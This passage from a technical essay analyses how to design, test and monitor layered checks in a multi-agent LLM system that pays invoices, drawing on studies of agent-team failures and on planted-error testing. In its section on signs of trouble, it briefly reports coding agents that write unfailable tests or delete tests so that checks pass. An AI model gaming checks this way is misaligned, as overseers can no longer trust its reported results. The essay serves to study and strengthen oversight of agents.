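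The depth of checking can depend on the stakes, with a €40 invoice going through two gates and a €40,000 invoice going through all of them. In a separate test of Elina's system, thorough checking produced four more findings per trial than light checking. But a gate has to decide which level applies, and that gate can fail. If the reader misreads €41,500 as €4,150, the draft gets only the light check. A supplier can also get the light check by splitting an invoice into smaller ones. The purchase order is a better basis for the decision than the record under review.

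Most of Elina's false alarms came from a switch to the strictest level of checking. The switch happened because a mechanism for handling unreliable agents carried its count of past failures from one trial to the next. At the strictest level, every item needed a provenance record, but the rule checked only one place for it and rejected 22 correct pieces of work whose provenance was recorded elsewhere.

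Some actions can go ahead before the check if somebody can undo them. The company could enter an invoice in its books at once and have a judge review the expense category overnight, because a bookkeeper can reverse the entry. But others may rely on the entry before the review. A manager who sees that the budget is spent may cancel an order, and reversing the entry won't restore the order. The chance to undo an action can also expire. The company can cancel a payment scheduled for tomorrow only until the bank's deadline, so the executor should not send anything until all its checks are complete.

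### Conflicts, retries, drift and access

Two contracts that each look correct can together make a task impossible. Suppose one requires the bank account on a draft to match the invoice and another requires it to match the supplier register. If a supplier changes banks and the register still lists the old account, no draft satisfies both. The worker uses the new account and the coordinator refuses the draft because it doesn't match the register. The worker then tries the old account, which doesn't match the invoice. More capable agents won't help, because the fault is in the contracts. After the second refusal, the case should go to a person, along with the reasons for both refusals.

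Repetition of this sort is common in agent systems. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures from seven systems into 14 types, a scheme known as MAST. In the current version, based on 1,642 recorded runs, 15.7% of failures are needless repetitions of a step and 12.4% are failures to recognise when to stop. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in each of those systems shared an orchestrator and a workspace. It argues that step repetition, as MAST defines it, doesn't arise when each agent keeps its own context, so the 15.7% figure may not apply to layers with restricted inputs.

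Retry limits can multiply across layers. The invoice system has three internal boundaries. If each allows three attempts, and every refusal higher up restarts the layers below and resets their retry counters, the reader may process one invoice 27 times. The controller therefore needs one budget for the whole job as well as a limit at each boundary.

Contracts can also become inconsistent when people update them separately. If the finance department raises the payment limit from €10,000 to €15,000 in the coordinator's contract but forgets the executor's, every payment between those amounts passes the coordinator's check and fails the executor's. That is annoying but easy to notice. Forgetting to lower a limit is worse because no payment fails to reveal the mistake. A related fault occurred in Elina's insurance workflow, where agents correctly refused some claims, but a rule rejected the payout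 of zero because the contract still required the amount for a valid claim.

Finally, a checker needs access to whatever it checks against. If all four layers look up accounts in the supplier register, there are four sets of credentials to steal instead of one. LiteLLM's attackers seem to have got in through a security scanner, which needs broad access to work. The company can limit the damage by giving a checker a service that reports only whether an account matches a supplier. A thief who takes over that checker can then test guesses but can't copy or change the register.

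### What studies of agent teams found

Verification problems account for 23.5% of the failures in MAST. Missing or incomplete checks make up 8.2%, incorrect checks make up 9.1%, and the rest is work that ended too early. Adding checks addresses only the first group, which by this count is less than half of the checking failures. The two larger categories in MAST are faults in system design and misunderstandings between agents, which a check may catch but doesn't prevent.

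Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. In a centralised team, a coordinating agent reviews the workers' results before combining them. In an independent team, no agent compares the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate. A hybrid team has a coordinator, and its workers also communicate directly with each other.

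| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Average turns | Error amplification in the recorded runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent team | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised team | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised team | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid team | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The contrast between 17.2 and 4.4 is weaker evidence for checking than it looks. The measure estimates how much extra work failed coordination causes, so 17.2 doesn't mean that unchecked teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. When Kim and colleagues counted failed tasks instead, they put the amplification at about 1.1 to 1.3. Amplification also did not significantly predict success once they accounted for the other measures of coordination.

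Teams with some form of verification made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where numerical answers are easier to check. But the centralised team completed no more tasks than a single agent and took almost four times as many turns. By the researchers' count, it also completed less than a third as many tasks per token. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, reached 12.4% in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams.

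The averages cover tasks with very different results. In financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions at the same time, the centralised team succeeded in 63.1% of cases and the single agent in 34.9%. In a planning game where each step depended on the last, the team succeeded in 28.2% and the single agent in 56.8%. Paying an invoice is closer to the planning game, because its steps also depend on each other.

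But the study changed the division of labour and the checking together, so it can't isolate the effect of adding a check to a system whose work is already divided among agents. It also used a fixed budget, whereas a company can buy more tokens. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current. That probably strengthens the main finding that extra agents tend not to help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The invoice company should first ask whether it needs four agents. One agent, with ordinary programs checking its record, draft and payment, would leave fewer handoffs to verify.

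### When a second check makes the first one worse

People may work less carefully when they know somebody else will check. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could reduce security in three ways. Additional guards can share a weakness or introduce one, since any of them might be working for the attacker. Each guard may do less because others are on duty. Managers who feel safer may take more risks.

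A second checker's benefit can disappear if both checkers relax. Suppose one careful clerk misses 10% of wrong payments. Two equally careful clerks whose misses are independent would together miss 1%. If each relaxes and misses 35%, together they miss about 12%, which is worse than one careful clerk alone. The second clerk stops helping once each misses about 32%.

Sagan's argument shows that extra protection can backfire, but not that it usually does. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. A simulation can test whether the reasoning is consistent, but it can't show how often real guards behave this way.

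At the invoice company, the main danger comes from the people around the agents. A clerk approves the batch because it has passed four layers, and whoever writes the reader's contract leaves out a rule because they expect the coordinator to catch the error. The company can counter this by having each person check something that no other layer checks, such as whether the work took place. Frequent refusals cause a related problem. Hegelich and colleagues argue that if a system blocks actions with unexplained error codes, its users soon learn to go around the checks or approve whatever appears. They don't measure this, but it is another reason to include the failed condition in each refusal.

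### The end-to-end argument

The most serious objection to checking at every layer is that the company needs a complete check at the end anyway. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argue this in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, using the example of a program that copies a file from one computer to another. A disk may return bad data, software may garble a block, the network may lose a packet, and either computer may crash. To guard every step, the program's author would have to defend against all of these, including faults in software that someone else wrote.

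A simpler method is to store a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents, alongside the original. When the copy is complete, the receiving computer reads it back from its own disk and recomputes the checksum. If the numbers differ, the program copies the file again. This check catches a fault from any step, and the program needs it no matter how reliable the network is. Checks along the way only reduce the number of retries, so only better performance can justify them.

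Omitting the final check had led to corrupted files on a network at MIT. Its gateways, the computers that pass data between local networks, verified a checksum on each hop, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. These checks worked, but they didn't protect data inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once per million bytes while copying from one buffer to another, which corrupted parts of an operating system's source code. The owners had to compare their files with old printouts.

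*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) similarly concludes that AI systems can fail because of how their components interact, even when each works as designed, so checking every component can't replace checking the whole. Cemri and colleagues found that low-level checks at the last stage, such as whether a program compiles, were not enough. Adding one check against the overall objective raised success by 15.6%.

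Just before paying, the invoice company's executor could compare the payment with the original invoice, the purchase order, the proof of delivery, the payment history and a confirmed bank account. If it does all that, then by this argument the earlier checks can't make the payment any more correct.

Performance can be a very good reason to add checks at the lower levels. Saltzer and colleagues acknowledge that if a network loses one message in a hundred, the time to transfer a file grows exponentially with its length. A file of 100 messages arrives intact 37% of the time, and one of 500 messages less than 1% of the time. Similarly, if each step of an agent's job is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step job needs 1.7 full attempts on average and a fifty-step job needs 13. For long jobs, early checks can determine whether the system finishes at an acceptable price.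 Saltzer and colleagues suggest starting with whatever reliability is easy to get at the lower levels, then seeing whether the remaining errors cause too many retries. For agents, that means putting gates early and expensive checks near the end.

There are three arguments that early checks do more than save time. The first is that an agent may do something irreversible before the final check. Copying a file again does no harm, but an agent may email a supplier, order goods or move a robot halfway through a job. The care robot of Bensalem and colleagues might already be in a resident's room by the time a final check showed that nobody had authorised its plan. This argument is sound, but it applies to fewer systems than it seems to, because a designer can often postpone the irreversible step until after the final check. The invoice company already does this by letting only the executor send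 money. It would need an earlier check if, for example, the worker could accept a supplier's early-payment discount by email.

Another argument for intermediate checks is that a failed final check doesn't show where the fault is. This hardly matters for a file transfer, because most transmission faults are random and a second attempt usually succeeds. Agents tend to repeat their mistakes, so restarting the whole chain will often produce the same error. Saltzer and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they treat two or more failures of the same transfer as a sign that something needs repair. But the company can find a fault without checking every artefact at every layer. It can store each record and draft with its evidence, and examine them only when a final check fails. With 50 wrong drafts in 1,000, that may well be cheaper than running every intermediate check on all 1,000. Early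 checks are better when failures are frequent or redoing the later work is expensive.

The last reply is that the evidence needed for a check may be gone by the end. A checksum sent with a file can show whether the copy is right, but nothing so short can show whether a finished payment, report or program is right. The reviewer in Singh and Pawar's chain, for example, saw polished prose but no company filings. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance.

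A defender of the end-to-end argument can reply that the designer should pass the evidence on to the final checker. This works for the invoice file, the purchase order and the position of each figure, but the final checker must then read everything and have access to every system, which makes it the most valuable target in the company for attackers. The designer also can't pass on information that nobody wrote down. The manager who ordered "advisory work, March" can say in early April whether the adviser did it. By the time an auditor asks in December, the manager may have left, so this check should happen at the layer where somebody still knows the answer.

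## Testing the stack and keeping it working

Before the invoice company pays real suppliers this way, it needs to test the checks on a copy of the system that can't send money. Reading the contracts isn't enough, because the program that applies a correct contract may be broken, and two sound checks may still miss errors in the same drafts. On the copy, the company can plant known errors at each boundary, then switch layers off, then alter the sources that the layers share.

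### Planting known errors

To plant an error, testers put a small program called an interceptor at a boundary, where it changes an artefact after one layer has sent it and before the next receives it. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) places interceptors between agents and their tools, models, fellow agents and guardrail checks, and writes every planted fault to a separate record. Testers can then compare what the layers caught with what was really there. For each error, they should write down the right response in advance:

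| Planted error | Where it enters | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits of the total swapped | The reader's record | The worker returns the record to the reader |
| One line left out and the total reduced to match | The reader's record | The worker finds that the new total isn't in the file |
| Another valid bank account | The worker's draft | The coordinator refuses the draft |
| An invoice that the company has already paid | Incoming mail | The coordinator refuses the draft |
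| A payment raised by €100 after approval | The batch | The executor finds that the hashes differ |
| An invoice for goods that never arrived | Incoming mail | The delivery check refuses the draft |
| No reply from the judge | The worker's check | The worker holds the record |

The test set should include many omissions. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models were worse at detecting missing steps in an argument than contradictions or invented content, and their success varied across repeats of the same call. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted faults in the messages between agents. Of the failures caused by readable but incomplete messages, 76.2% gave no immediate sign of trouble, whereas all the failures caused by lost or late final evidence were immediately apparent.

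Zhou and colleagues took two precautions worth copying. They also ran every task without a fault, through the same interceptor, so they could tell which failures the fault had caused. And they checked whether each fault had reached its target. They excluded the 318 of 16,200 planned faults that had not, which was usually a sign that the run had ended early.

The last row of the table is easy to forget. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared AI reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and scripts. An audit of the records found that 14 failed calls had been counted as reviews with no findings. In a payment system, the same mistake would approve a draft because the judge had crashed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in 25 of 58 runs of an agent team. The model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating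 agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

The test program can be faulty too. Codeminer42's *How Far Can AI Self-Validate Rails Code?* describes a bug that added 7 percentage points to the measured share of planted code errors caught. Nobody noticed the bug until the developers reorganised the checks.

If the worker catches all 30 swapped totals in a test, its miss rate for such errors could still be nearly 10%. The testers should also send through a few hundred correct invoices, because a layer that refuses everything would pass every test in the table.

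### Switching layers off

When the worker refuses a bad total, the test doesn't show whether the coordinator would have caught it. The testers therefore set the worker's check to accept everything while the worker keeps drafting payments. They run the same planted errors again and count how many more reach payment. Then they restore the worker's check and do the same for the next layer.

Switching off one check at a time can give misleading results when two layers check for the same error. Suppose the testers plant 100 wrong bank accounts, and both the coordinator and the executor catch all of them. Each check looks useless because switching it off alone lets nothing through, but switching off both lets all 100 through. The testers should therefore also switch off all the checks for a given error at once.

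Testers can save time by having every check assess every artefact and only record its verdict. They can then use a spreadsheet to work out which artefacts any combination of checks would have stopped. This doesn't work once a rejection changes the work itself, such as when the reader agent extracts the total again, and testers then need to run the combinations for real.

Testers can also weaken a check without removing it. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) made a checker accept wrong results with a probability of 0.65. Its main tests fixed the random draws so that every system compared faced the same faults. Otherwise, one system may look better because it faced an easier set of faults.

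Some checks aren't worth keeping. In *The Tax on the Happy Path*, Meiklejohn (2026) asks whether a gate catches failures that the other checks would miss, and whether that justifies the burden it adds over its lifetime. He decided to drop one that failed this test, a gate that required agents to file a permit with each code change. According to *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026), it caught agents that forgot the permit but let broken code through if the permit was filled in correctly. The invoice company shouldn't judge its checks by live results alone, though. A check for altered bank accounts may catch nothing for a year and then stop a theft, so testing it with planted errors is fairer.

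### Altering a common source

To test for a false register, the testers copy the register, change one supplier's account number in the copy, and submit an invoice with the same false number. The executor should refuse to pay, because the separate record of the phone call contains a different account number.

They repeat this test for each source in the dependency map, one at a time, after writing down which layer should detect the problem. If nobody can name a layer, the company has found a gap in its checks before running the test.

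*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes software for running such tests. It records every tool response in a normal run, then replays the run with one response changed, so the first difference in the agent's behaviour comes from that change. In one case, the researchers replaced India's current population with the figure from the 2011 census. Three of five agents reported it as current, although the tool response included the year. Across 40 tests with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data, the best agent passed 29 and the worst 13. The agents included older models such as GPT-4.1 mini, and the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, so the scores are more useful as a reason to run the test than as a prediction of its result.

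Some tests need to make several sources fail together. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, agents could recover lost evidence through an unaffected route, but not when the same fault had reached every route. If the company treats the register's nightly copy as a backup, the testers should alter the register and the copy together.

### Measuring correlated misses

These tests show whether the stack has a check that can catch each kind of error. They don't show how often two checks miss the same one, and the value of a second check depends on that. Han gives a method that uses the system's own records:

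1. Collect wrong outputs that the system itself produced. Someone must establish that they are wrong without relying on the checks.
2. Ask the checker for two separate verdicts on each.
3. Count how often a verdict accepts the output, and how often both do.

If m₁ is the share that a single verdict accepts and m₂ the share that both accept, the correlation is:

ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁))

Suppose the company has 1,000 wrong outputs. Each verdict accepts 300 of them, and both verdicts accept 153. Independent verdicts would both accept about 90. So:

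ρ = (0.153 − 0.09) / 0.21 = 0.30

This version suits a judge, whose answers vary. A gate always repeats itself, so its ρ is 1 and the second verdict is wasted. For two different checks with miss rates p₁ and p₂, and a joint miss rate p₁₂, the company can rearrange the earlier formula for unequal checks:

ρ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

If the worker misses 20% of wrong amounts, the coordinator misses 10% and both miss 5%, then ρ is 0.03/0.12, or 0.25.

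Ordinary logs aren't quite enough for this. A live system stops at the first refusal, so a draft that the first check catches never reaches the second. The company has to send those drafts to the second check anyway, without acting on the verdict. If it collects only refused drafts, it leaves out the errors that passed every check, and the measured miss rate comes out too low. Somebody also has to check a random sample of the payments that went out against delivery records and supplier statements.

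Missing verdicts can also distort the result. One of Xin's marking programs gave no verdict on answers written as percentages or intervals, so a comparison based on that program alone would have left those answers out. The company should count missing verdicts separately.

An estimate of 0.30 is accurate to within about 0.06 with 1,000 wrong outputs, but could be off by nearly 0.3 with only 50. At an error rate of 5%, the company needs 20,000 drafts to collect 1,000 wrong ones. The drafts should come from many suppliers, because a thousand errors from five suppliers could amount to a few problems repeated many times. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge was wrong in only 4.72% of its verdicts, but its errors clustered in a similar way on particular questions, and it wrongly accepted more often than it wrongly rejected.

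#### Why a blind spot is harder to measure

Han simulated two cases that differed only in the hardest tenth of the errors. The checker always accepted these errors in the first case and accepted them 97% of the time in the second. If half the outputs are right to begin with, no number of checks can raise reliability above 91% in the first case, but it can approach 100% in the second.

Five verdicts per error were too few to distinguish errors that are always accepted from errors that are almost always accepted. An error with a 97% chance of acceptance is accepted five times in a row 86% of the time. It is accepted fifty times in a row only 22% of the time, so fifty verdicts were enough to show the difference clearly.

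Fifty verdicts on each of 1,000 errors means 50,000 calls, or about €900 at the 1.8 cents per check assumed earlier. Many companies can afford that, but it still won't distinguish an error that the judge always accepts from one that it accepts 99% of the time. If the aim is to improve the system, I think fewer verdicts are enough. The team can then sort the errors that passed every time by cause and ask what evidence would have exposed each one.

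### What planted errors can and cannot measure

Planted errors let testers estimate ρ without waiting for the agents to make mistakes. However, Han warns against using artificial errors or those of another system, because they may be easier to catch than the agents' own.

Artificial errors may not behave like real ones, even when they resemble them closely. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), training models on artificial errors didn't teach them to correct their own, even though the artificial errors covered nearly all the kinds the models made. The experiment was about training, so it is only indirect evidence about tests.

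Planted errors are still necessary because they show whether any layer can catch a given kind of error, including kinds such as fraud that may not appear in a year of records. The system's own errors show how often the checks fail and whether they fail on the same errors. *OptArgus* (2026) therefore tests its error detector separately on clean, planted and natural cases, and notes that one natural case may contain several interacting errors.

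In Song's comparison using planted errors, two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than from diversity.

Natural errors are hard to collect after the fact. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) tried to test a pre-execution checker on recorded agent runs, but failed because later steps depended on the results of earlier ones. The invoice company can avoid this problem by storing every artefact and its evidence each time the artefact crosses a boundary.

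### Signs of trouble in use

A layer that never rejects anything may be receiving perfect work, or its check may have stopped working, for example by counting an empty query result as a match. *What I Learned Building a Correctness-Gated Multi-Agent Workflow for Research* (Miranda, 2026) describes coding agents that write tests which can't fail, or delete the tests so that the automatic checks pass. The company can find out whether each layer's check still works by sending the layer a planted error every week, in the test copy, with the live contract and settings.

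Constant agreement between layers is harder to interpret, because two layers that each accept 95% of drafts at random will agree on 90.5% of them. Agreement on wrong drafts is more informative, but it needs a baseline. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured how often language-model judges repeated a cheaper model's answer when that model was confidently wrong. The judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of verdicts, compared with a baseline of 50.3% based on how often they gave that answer in similar cases.

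Retries may rise because of a new invoice layout, a change of model or a contract that no longer fits. More retries also give a wrong total more chances to pass. If a judge misses a wrong total 10% of the time and its misses are independent, the chance of one getting through in three attempts is 27%.

When clerks override rejections by hand, someone should find out whether they were right. If so, the rule needs fixing; otherwise, people have learned to bypass the check. The stack needs a recorded bypass for emergencies, since Meiklejohn's permit gate also blocked an urgent repair.

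There is no normal rejection rate to compare these signs with. The developer Rothrock's field record covers 5,109 checks in eight projects over 97 days, with 1,450 genuine rejections (28%), or about 15 a day. This is good evidence that checks can keep finding faults in daily work long after the initial tests. But all eight projects reflect one developer's habits and judgment of which rejections were genuine. The rate also depends on how strict the rules are and how often faulty work is resubmitted, and it doesn't measure how much faulty work passed. The company should compare each layer with its own past results and investigate sudden changes.

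### What to test again after a change

| What changed | What to run again |
|---|---|
| The model behind an agent | The planted errors, then the miss rates and ρ on a new collection of that agent's errors |
| The model behind a judge | The stored wrong and correct artefacts, the planted errors, and ρ with every check it backs up |
| A prompt or contract | The planted errors for that contract, correct invoices, and cases that the neighbouring contracts also cover |
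| A tool or library | Timeouts, empty replies and stale data from that tool, and the hash of the installed version |
| A data source | The altered-source test, after updating the dependency map |

The first row takes the most work and is the easiest to skip, but the old miss rate no longer applies, because a stronger model's errors may be subtler.

A provider may also change a model without any action by the company. Song recorded which model each review requested but not which version the provider served. The company should log the served version where the provider reports it, and run a small fixed set of test cases every day.

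After repairing a fault, testers should rerun the same fault, as Mazumder and Lia's software does. They also need some cases that nobody uses for repairs, or they will learn only that the system now handles the errors on their list.

### What to do when a layer rejects

Catching an error helps little if the system then repeats it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that something had flagged a problem in 31% of them. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the wrong information, and no response removed it fully. Returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the agents would have repeated the error. A language model made these classifications, and no human had yet checked a sample, so the counts may change.

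The right response depends on the cause:

- **Retry** when the fault is temporary. In Mazumder and Lia's tests, retries raised the weakest agent's success after a timeout from 3 cases in 10 to all 10, but barely helped with stale data.
- **Return to the level at fault** when the contract identifies it. The reader extracts a misread total again, and the controller discards every draft based on the old one.
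- **Abstain** when the evidence is missing or nobody can trust it. If the delivery records are unavailable, the invoice waits.
- **Call a person** when two sources conflict, a rule doesn't fit the case, or the retries have run out.

As in VReAct, the number of retries must be finite. A crash or an empty reply counts as no verdict, and no payment goes out without a verdict.

### An acceptance list for the invoice system

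1. For every kind of wrong payment that the company has listed, at least one layer has refused all 30 planted examples.
2. The system holds the payment when any check crashes, times out or returns nothing.
3. The testers know what gets through without each layer, and without each group of layers that look for the same error.
4. A false account in the supplier register does not lead to a payment, even when the invoice shows the same account.
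5. The company has estimated ρ from its own wrong drafts wherever it relies on two checks together. Until it has enough of them, it counts only the better check.
6. Clerks can deal with the correct invoices that the layers refuse on a normal day.
7. Every rejection names the failed condition, and every series of retries ends in a correct draft, a held invoice or a person.
8. A named employee reviews the weekly planted errors, the retries and the overrides, and can stop payments after a change until the tests have passed again.
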